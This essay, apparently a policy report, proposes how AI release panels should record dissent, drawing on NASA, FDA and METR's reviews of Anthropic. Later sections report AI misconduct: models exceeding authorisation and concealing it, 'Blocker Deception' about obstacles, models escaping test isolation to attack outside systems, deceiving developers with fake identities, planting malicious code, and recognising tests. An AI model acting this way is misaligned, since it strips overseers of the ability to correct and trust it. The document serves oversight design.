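Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing is almost no evidence that Griffin was right. If the chance of losing the shuttle on each flight was 0.7%, roughly what the engineers' rating implied, Discovery would still have landed safely 99.3% of the time. If the true chance was ten times smaller, it would have done so 99.93% of the time. So the landing favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.006 to 1. Pictures of how much foam came off would have been more informative, and managers had fitted new cameras partly for that reason. But even those pictures could not show whether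 the launch was a sensible risk given what NASA knew in June.

The certificate is more useful than the shuttle's landing for judging the decision, because it lists the risk to the shuttle separately from the risk to the crew and shows who accepted each. NASA published it before the launch, within three days of the review, which let outsiders check how managers had described the dissent. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, had told reporters that the two officials were no-go but did not object to flying. That was a fair summary, but he had also said that the board "as a whole was go", which would have been misleading if it were the only record.

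### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA's protection of dissenting opinions grew out of the investigation into the loss of Columbia, as NASA (2013) explains. So did its technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or health with funding separate from that of the programmes they check. In its governance handbook, which it amended in December 2023, NASA (2020) gives anyone who has to take a position on a decision three choices. They can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent then goes through these steps:

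1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it through the formal process.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, followed by their own positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present these together to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result, or with how managers reached it, can appeal to the level above, and if necessary all the way to the Administrator.
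5. A manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the people above them.

The joint statement of facts is the part most worth copying. It would have quickly shown, for example, that Griffin and the engineers meant different numbers of flights by "probable". It also makes it harder for either side to describe the other's position unfairly to a busy executive.

NASA expects technical authorities to look for people who may disagree, help them make their case and try to settle the disagreement before it becomes a formal dissent. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, add that the agency forbids retribution. They also describe "churn", which most often occurs when a programme accepts a risk but people keep arguing about it because nobody has filed a dissent that would force a resolution.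 A formal procedure can therefore save managers time, although Hyde and colleagues warn that even the threat of a dissent can delay a decision.

NASA sets a high bar for using the procedure. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA training slides, lists remarks that do not qualify, including "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." This keeps trivial complaints away from the Administrator. However, O'Connor and Scolese would have had trouble qualifying, since they could live with the launch and said they would not appeal. The handbook's second choice, to disagree but support the decision, requires no record. An AI company should therefore make it easier to record an objection than to appeal. Otherwise it will lose the objections of people who are worried but willing to defer.

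A formal dissent must also have "a clear and sound rationale". This requirement is reasonable when engineers disagree about measurements, but it can put the burden of proof on the person raising the concern, as happened before the Challenger launch. On an AI panel, "none of our tests could detect this" should count as a sound rationale.

### Dissent at other bodies

The explanations FDA committee members give after a vote can matter more than the totals. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* reports that the FDA says it pays more attention to the thinking behind the votes. But members have only a minute or so to explain a decision that may have taken all day, and the agency does not have to respond.

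IPCC participants rarely use their right to have differing views recorded, partly because the authors can usually soften a sentence until everyone accepts it. The report therefore records few dissents, and readers cannot tell how many objections the authors resolved and how many they only avoided by softening the wording.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has long had two procedures for dissent. Employees can refuse to concur with a document before the agency adopts it, and their reasons then go to the manager who has to sign it. If the agency has already taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel, including someone chosen from a list the employee suggests, examines the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal.

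In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this second procedure to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that it could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. But he received a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision, and the Commission published the file.

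| Body | How people dissent | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | A named vote and a spoken explanation | The FDA takes it into account but owes no reply |
| IPCC | A differing view, recorded on request | Nothing further |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A written non-concurrence or differing professional opinion | A manager responds, or a new panel reviews it |
| NASA | A formal dissent with a joint statement of facts | The next level decides, with a right of appeal |
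| Anthropic's external reviewers | Published "areas of disagreement" | The company owes no reply |

The reviewers in the last row are outsiders who comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports. Under the company's policy, a full external review must cover whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is, which key claims the reviewer disputes and how to reduce the risks. Anthropic also asks reviewers to judge its redactions, especially whether anything removed from the public version is material to their disagreements. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

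### What METR disagreed with

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. In October, METR (2025) objected that Claude Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the company's tests would miss. METR thought this unlikely, so it only slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion. In March, METR (2026) doubted that the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise them. It had also found minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, but it still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low.

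METR's criticism two months later was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

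Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer than that. Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but warned that the follow-up could bias the results, since people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation. The same could easily happen on a release panel. If the chair asks only the objectors to explain themselves, some will withdraw their objections while mistakes among the other members go unnoticed, so the chair should question both groups or neither.

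METR judged each of the report's main claims separately on three points: whether the company had presented enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It accepted that the risk was very low but concluded that the report had not established this. A yes-or-no vote would have hidden that objection. METR also graded its disagreements as minor, significant or critical, with "critical" meaning serious enough to put the main conclusion in doubt. It found no critical disagreements, but explained that it might have found some without outside evidence.

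That evidence included Opus 4.6's months of public use without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's March review had relied on similar evidence. Such a record is a good reason for a reviewer to agree after a release, but a panel deciding beforehand cannot use it. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion.

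The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, so it wrote an updated version without that objection, but it also published the original and recommended that people read that one. Companies should likewise keep objections on file after someone fixes the problem. Otherwise, the first draft will look better than it was, and nobody will learn how often objectors are right.

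The value of these reviews also depends on who controls their publication. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of the survey, but did not. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR then approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic still had a veto but had made no redactions, and that they had not changed any conclusion during the company's review. An unused veto may still make reviewers more cautious about what they write.

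That month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

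*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the statement in Anthropic's public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the company's admission in a private report that the speed-up might well have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The 0.03 difference between that figure and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so "about two" would have been a more honest summary.

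METR disclosed in a companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know that METR disagreed and roughly what about, but they cannot check most of its reasons.

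This disagreement also came too late to affect a release. The report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, and the review appeared 16 weeks after that date. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thought the Trust should at least request one next time. Publishing a disagreement months later can improve the next assessment, but the company would have to get the review before its executives decide if it is to improve the decision itself.

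### How often the FDA overrules its committees

The best data on how often a decision-maker rejects a panel's advice come from the FDA. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which a committee voted. The agency's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three quarters of those, the agency was more restrictive than the committee, usually because it declined to approve a product the committee had supported.

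The FDA disagreed more often with divided committees than with united ones, which is sensible if a close vote is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues found no link between disagreement and media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or speeches by the public. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports that the FDA was more restrictive than its committees in 62 cases and less restrictive in 21. Only eight of those 21 were approvals of new products. Another twelve were safety actions, such as a new warning, that a committee had recommended and the agency did not take within a year. Only 27 meetings in the study were about safety actions, so the FDA was far more willing to ignore a call for a new warning than a vote against a new drug.

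A later study seems to show the opposite pattern. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, including some without votes. They found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes they could compare. When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA had usually approved it against the committee's advice.

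The two studies differ mainly in how long the researchers waited before counting the FDA's actions. Zhang and colleagues counted those within a year. Daval and colleagues counted at one year and again in November 2022, and their two counts for new drugs were very different.

| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
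| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was the stricter side | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

At one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 73% of disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study. But many companies later submitted more data and won approval. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. Many of the late approvals therefore did not really overrule the committee, because it had never seen the evidence the FDA finally relied on. The FDA could have asked the committee to vote again, but it did so for only eight drugs. The committee changed its vote from no to yes on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight.

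Other counts are similar. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement between the FDA and its committees across 88 meetings. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a study in which the FDA approved a product against its committee's advice only six times in six years. McKenzie reports that two of the three reversals in 2025 were approvals after a negative vote.

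High agreement doesn't show that the committees have much influence. Most votes are favourable and the FDA eventually approves most of these drugs, so the two would often agree by chance. In the November 2022 figures, committees had supported 71% of the new drugs and the FDA had approved 78%. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time. They actually matched 88% of the time, but Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The committees may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the way the agency organised the meeting may lead to agreement.

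Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, thought the results suggested that the FDA was looking for reasons to approve drugs and was really asking its committees what stood in the way (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). She thought this acceptable if it reflected what the public wanted, but not if it reflected the industry's influence. An AI company's executives would probably also treat a no-go vote as a list of problems to fix. That can be a good use of the vote, provided the panel sees the fixes before the release.

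Nobody can calculate comparable figures for AI companies, because none of them publishes what its advisers recommended. A company could publish how many times a year its executives overruled a panel, and in which direction, without revealing anything about its models.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's most controversial recent disagreement with a committee was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on a placebo in one trial, but not in the other.

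An advisory committee met in November 2020 and voted on whether the successful trial, considered by itself, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. In the vote mentioned earlier, on whether that trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness in light of everything else, ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer also thought the evidence was inadequate.

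In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA overruled the committee without having asked it to vote on the question that decided the approval, which was whether clearing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

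Three members of the committee resigned within days. One, Aaron Kesselheim, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent US history. He also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so he is not a neutral observer of how the FDA treats its advisers, though its figures come from public records. Another who resigned, David Knopman, had not taken part in the November meeting because he had worked on one of the trials.

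The FDA does not usually explain why it rejects a negative vote, but this time it did. According to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022), the agency's medical review included a "response and rebuttal" to the committee's concerns, which Daval and other researchers praised as a prototype for future disagreements. The written answer was good but did not restore trust, probably because the committee had no chance to reply. If the FDA had called the members back and asked them about amyloid, they might still have voted no, but they would have been voting on the real reason for the approval.

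Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for drugs of this kind only under strict conditions, and few patients received aducanumab. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. The company attributed this to its priorities rather than to any new concern about safety or effectiveness.

So the withdrawal does not prove that the committee was right, just as Discovery's landing does not prove that Griffin was. The trial that could have settled whether aducanumab worked never finished. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, after a trial showed that it modestly slowed patients' decline and a committee unanimously supported it. The FDA's theory about amyloid now looks better than it did in 2021, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence for aducanumab that the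 committee voted on.

### What a dissent record should contain

These cases suggest what members of an AI panel should write down when they disagree with a release:

- the version of the model and the form of access they are objecting to
- the claim in the safety case that they reject, and whether they think it is false or merely unproven
- their own estimate of the risk, with a range
- what evidence would change their minds, and what they would expect to see after the release if they are right
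- whether they accept the decision-maker's right to go ahead or want to appeal.

A biologist might write, in half a page, that the company puts the chance of outsiders getting past the model's biology safeguards within a month at 2%, that 20% is more realistic because the testers had only three days, and that two more weeks of testing would settle the question. Executives can then choose between doing the extra testing and accepting a specific risk, which they couldn't do if the biologist had written only "I have concerns about biosecurity."

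The person who decides should answer every recorded objection in writing before the release, even if the answer is only that the risk is worth taking. If a member appeals or executives want to overrule the panel, a body above the executives, such as a board committee, should review the decision while it can still stop the release. That body needs the original objection as well as management's summary of it. It also needs a deadline, perhaps three working days, so that no one can block a release indefinitely by filing an appeal. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust already receive internal feedback on Risk Reports, so the company would mainly have to send it before the decision instead of after.

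Executives could reasonably worry that such records will leak. A detailed objection may describe exactly how to get past a safeguard, and it would be useful to a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer. But the company needs most of this information in writing anyway to fix the problem. It can keep the technical details in a restricted annex and circulate only the disputed claim and the member's estimate. For anything the company publishes, a good model is METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. A company that keeps no record to avoid embarrassment in court also loses its best evidence that it considered the danger seriously.

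Records can also expose people to blame. O'Connor and Scolese at first declined interviews, then had to explain to the national press why they had voted against a launch they were willing to accept. Most employees would find that daunting, and a rule against retribution can't stop a manager from quietly preferring more agreeable colleagues. But a signed objection protects the objector if things go wrong. It also makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody warned them, which is probably one reason some would rather not have it. Griffin handled this well by stating publicly that the decision was his.

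Defensive voting is the most serious of these problems. Members who think that a wrong go will ruin their reputations, and that nobody will ever notice a wrong no-go, have a reason to object to everything. On the earlier nine-member panel, four objections block a release. If members who privately favour release voted no-go one time in five to protect themselves, the panel would release 0.8% of unsafe models instead of 2.5%, but it would hold back 62% of safe ones instead of 27%. At the same cost ratio of 100, the total damage over 1,000 models would rise from 496 units to about 635.

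Asking members who vote go for the same written reasons and risk estimates as those who object would help more than making dissent secret. Objections would then no longer be the only votes explained in writing, and a member who gives every model a 20% chance of disaster would soon have a record of poor estimates. Secrecy would not fix the problem, since members could still fear being on the wrong side if the votes came out. The company should also review delayed releases to see whether the extra testing found anything. This can't identify every wrong no-go, but a member whose objections have led to ten delays and no discoveries should have to explain the next objection more carefully.

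## Conditional approval, staged release and reopening the decision

If the ballot offers only go and no-go, the panel has to treat a biologist's request for two more weeks of testing as a refusal or ignore it. Including intermediate options in the vote avoids this, provided the panel says exactly what each one requires.

| Option | What the panel has to specify | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
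| Delay for a named test | The test, the result that would allow release, and the date | No likely result would change the decision |
| Release to selected users | Who gets access, what they must report, and what would end the restriction | The people most likely to cause harm are the ones left out |
| Release with safeguards | Which safeguards must work, and how well | Attackers get round the safeguards or remove them |
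| Approval that lapses unless renewed | The expiry date and the evidence needed for renewal | So many customers depend on the model that nobody dares to let the approval lapse |

A conditional approval should set a condition that somebody can check, such as "stop accepting new customers if testers get past the biology safeguards in under 20 hours". An instruction to "keep monitoring biological risks" does not limit the release, so a panel that adds only that has in effect approved it unconditionally.

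### When a test is worth the delay

Suppose a safe release has a benefit of 20, an unsafe one does harm of 100, and 10% of models are unsafe. If a company immediately releases 100 such models, the 90 safe ones have a total benefit of 1,800 and the 10 unsafe ones do total harm of 1,000. The net benefit is 800, or 8 per model.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of unsafe models, wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, and causes a delay that loses 1 per model. The company releases 81 safe models, worth 1,620, and two unsafe ones, for a loss of 200. Subtracting 100 for the delays leaves 1,320, or 13.2 per model. Testing first would still be better if the delay lost less than 6.2 per model.

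Whether to test depends on how likely the model is to be unsafe before testing. With these figures, the company should release at once if that chance is below about 3.7%, and hold the model back without testing if it is above about 45%. If the test catches fewer than 28% of unsafe models, perhaps because the models detect it, it gives too little protection to justify delaying release and wrongly stopping some safe models.

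A model that passes has only a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, so a second test of the same quality and price would not be worth the wait. Panel members who always want one more test will eventually be wrong, even if they care a great deal about safety.

A model that fails is slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, since the test stops nine safe models for every eight unsafe ones. The company should find out why the model failed before giving up on it. But it should not keep running the test until the model passes, because an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a single test and, if the results are independent, a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

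### Limits that can stop a launch after the review

NASA's flight readiness board may say go days or weeks before a launch, and the weather or equipment can change in that time. The countdown therefore can't finish unless both are within written limits, called launch commit criteria. For astronaut flights on SpaceX's Falcon 9, for example, the sustained wind near the top of the pad must not exceed 30 miles per hour. A reading outside its limit holds the countdown, as does a no-go in the launch-day poll.

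In May 2020 the board approved the first astronaut flight on SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Five days later, controllers called off the launch with less than 17 minutes to go, because the rocket might have triggered lightning. The mission launched three days later. The board's approval had always depended on the weather, so controllers could delay the launch without having to persuade the board that it had been wrong.

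These limits are useful mainly because engineers choose them before anyone is aboard a fuelled rocket. Their main weakness is that they cover only what somebody thought to write down. When Challenger launched in 1986, the air temperature was 36°F, which met the written minimum of 31°F, but the engineers who worried about the booster seals had no experience of a launch anywhere near that cold.

An AI panel could attach a similar list to its approval. The release would stop if:

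- the version about to go out differs from the one the testers examined
- the system that monitors for misuse is not working
- a new trick gets past a safeguard more often than a stated limit
- the security team is investigating a possible theft of the weights.

Staff could check all of these on the day without calling the panel back. Someone will eventually want an exception, so the list should also name who can grant one, and that person shouldn't be responsible for the launch date.

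### Approving drugs before the evidence is complete

Aducanumab reached the market through accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, while it runs a confirmatory trial. The FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

Many of the confirmatory trials came late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and for 35 of those 104 the trials were past their original completion dates.

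Many other accelerated approvals gave disappointing results. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, sometimes based on another stand-in measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. The drugs without a proven benefit may still work, but patients had taken them for years without knowing whether they did.

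Even a clear failure may not end an approval quickly. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Under this system, a company can keep selling its product during a delay, so it has little reason to hurry.

Congress partly fixed this in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. In the European Union, by contrast, conditional approvals expire after one year unless they are renewed. The company has to apply for each renewal, though regulators can keep granting them.

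An AI panel should copy both ideas by making sure the follow-up study starts before the release and by giving the approval an end date. A year would be too long for most frontier models, which may have a successor within months. Anthropic's policy sets no expiry date on permission to deploy a model. It also says Anthropic will keep to the safeguards described in a report or else "track and report" noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. So the company can weaken a safeguard that helped justify a release and tell readers afterwards.

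### Releasing to some users first

A staged release can loosen its controls as evidence comes in. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

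Measuring a stage in patients is better than measuring it in weeks, because a month with few patients provides little evidence. But patient counts are better at revealing common errors than rare ones. If one patient in 100 gets a harmful prescription, there is a 63% chance of at least one case among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. If the rate is one in 1,000, those chances are only about 10% and 39%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the short list of mild treatments, which limits how much harm a rare error can do. Frontier models are not restricted to a short list of low-risk uses, which is part of why they are useful.

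Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview by what they would do with it. The model, announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access for defensive use to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the Preview generally available, because it wanted to develop better safeguards before releasing models this capable more widely.

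These terms gave defenders a head start, which a simple go or no-go decision would not have done. The system card for Mythos Preview states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's executives chose it, and a panel applying only the written policy might never have considered it.

OpenAI has since staged two releases. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, it restricted GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had cleared, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Less than two weeks later, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the company was about to launch it widely.

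GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model refuses to write demonstration attacks, that safety systems can pause work resembling an attack, and that access for large organisations stays off until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer requests.

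Vetted users can reveal that a model deletes files without permission or misreports its work, but not how well its safeguards resist criminals, because vetting is meant to keep criminals out. A panel therefore learns little about misuse from an uneventful trial with 50 banks, and should ask for skilled testers to attack the safeguards separately before it widens access.

### The release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026

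On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The update was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent.

OpenAI shelved the model because of its test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Exceeding authorisation and failing to disclose it make each other worse, because a user can't correct an overstep that the model conceals.

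OpenAI made the decision itself, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls it seemingly unilateral. Neither that account nor the one by IANS mentions a panel or a vote, so it isn't clear what part the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee played. Still, the company gave up a major launch the day before its developer conference, which is good evidence that its tests can stop a release.

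Jackson also reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the failings. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads Oxford's AI governance initiative, welcomed the halt but warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. A panel can get this evidence by withholding some tests from the training team.

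Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the name "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce it.

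The new model had improved on one of the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 but had a weakness close to the other, and OpenAI released it with a safeguard. That may well have been right, since hiding a missing file is less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. But because "the bar" is not a number, outsiders can't tell whether it moved. If a panel delays a release, it should put the required score for the next version in writing before anyone builds that version.

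### Risks that begin before the release

A panel that meets only before public release would have missed some of the worst problems of 2026. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal evaluations, when the company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems. Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In both cases the harm came from testing that a panel would later have relied on.

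Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases. Companies have started to move their checks earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some development for two weeks in August, its first such pause over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before staff could widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card.

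In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), models are trained without internet access, and researchers can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. An agent can run many commands in 35 seconds, so the isolation has to hold until the stop takes effect.

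Panels should not require every test to be complete before allowing internal use, because internal use is one of the better tests. In July OpenAI described a model that could work alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A small, monitored rollout to staff revealed how often the model would take unauthorised actions, which ordinary tests had not shown. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company halted access, studied the incidents, turned them into new tests and then restored limited access.

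A panel could therefore approve internal use in stages too, starting with a few staff and no connection to outside systems. It would need to meet at least three times: before the riskiest training and testing, before wide internal use, and before public release. The early meetings could be short because the panel would consider narrower questions, such as whether the isolation is good enough for the test and whether staff can stop the model quickly.

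### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of these options assume that the company keeps control of the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw access, add a safeguard or let an approval lapse, because the copies run on other people's computers. Users can also undo safety training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company that runs the model itself can notice trouble and switch the model off in time to reduce the cost of an unsafe release from 100 to 30. Releasing at once is then worth 15, and testing first is worth 14.6, so the test is no longer worth the delay. For published weights the cost stays at 100, and testing first remains much better, at 13.2 against 8. The same evidence can justify a hosted release today and a further wait before publishing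 the weights. (This reasoning fails for any harm that switching the model off can't limit, such as the release of a virus.)

OpenAI treated its own open-weight model this way in 2025. Analytics Insight reported that the company postponed the release twice. The second delay was for more safety tests and came when OpenAI had planned to release the model within a week. Its researchers then trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI released the original model in August after concluding that even the dangerous version stayed below its "High" threshold. A panel should ask for this kind of test before approving open weights, because its decision covers every version that someone could make from them.

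### What should reopen a decision

The UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra on the day news of the cancelled update broke, 25 days after the model's release. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and planted malicious code in open-source projects. Jackson reports that it carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

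According to The Next Web, OpenAI had said before the release that Astra did not try to exceed its authorised scope in testing. Both results may be accurate, because the tests were different. But the later result casts doubt on a claim that helped to justify the release, and OpenAI's September decision concerned only the planned update. If a company applies new evidence only to its next model, a worse model may stay in use because it was released earlier.

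A panel should list the events that will reopen an approval when it gives the approval:

- an outside test contradicts a claim in the safety case
- someone gets past a safeguard much more easily than the panel assumed
- the company gives the model new tools, more time to work alone or a far larger group of users
- an incident or near miss occurs that the case for release called very unlikely
- somebody steals the weights
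- the company misses the deadline for a test it promised.

The company also needs to decide what happens while the panel reconsiders. Makena stayed on sale throughout the argument, and a model will also stay available unless the rules restrict access. For the most serious triggers, access should automatically return to the previous stage and stay there until the panel votes to widen it. Staff who monitor the model in use should have the authority to make this change immediately, because a panel may need days to meet.

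Only a few alarms should restrict access immediately. Most should start an investigation with a short deadline. If a company has 20 alarms and each goes off wrongly in one week out of 50, it will have at least one false alarm in about a third of all weeks. If every alarm cut off customers, the staff would soon find reasons to raise the limits.

The panel should also be able to reopen no-go decisions, or a wrong one could last for ever. The company should be able to return with a changed model, a stronger safeguard or a new test result, and the panel should promise to answer by a set date. A rival's launch or an approaching conference shouldn't be enough to get another vote.

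## Keeping the panel independent under pressure

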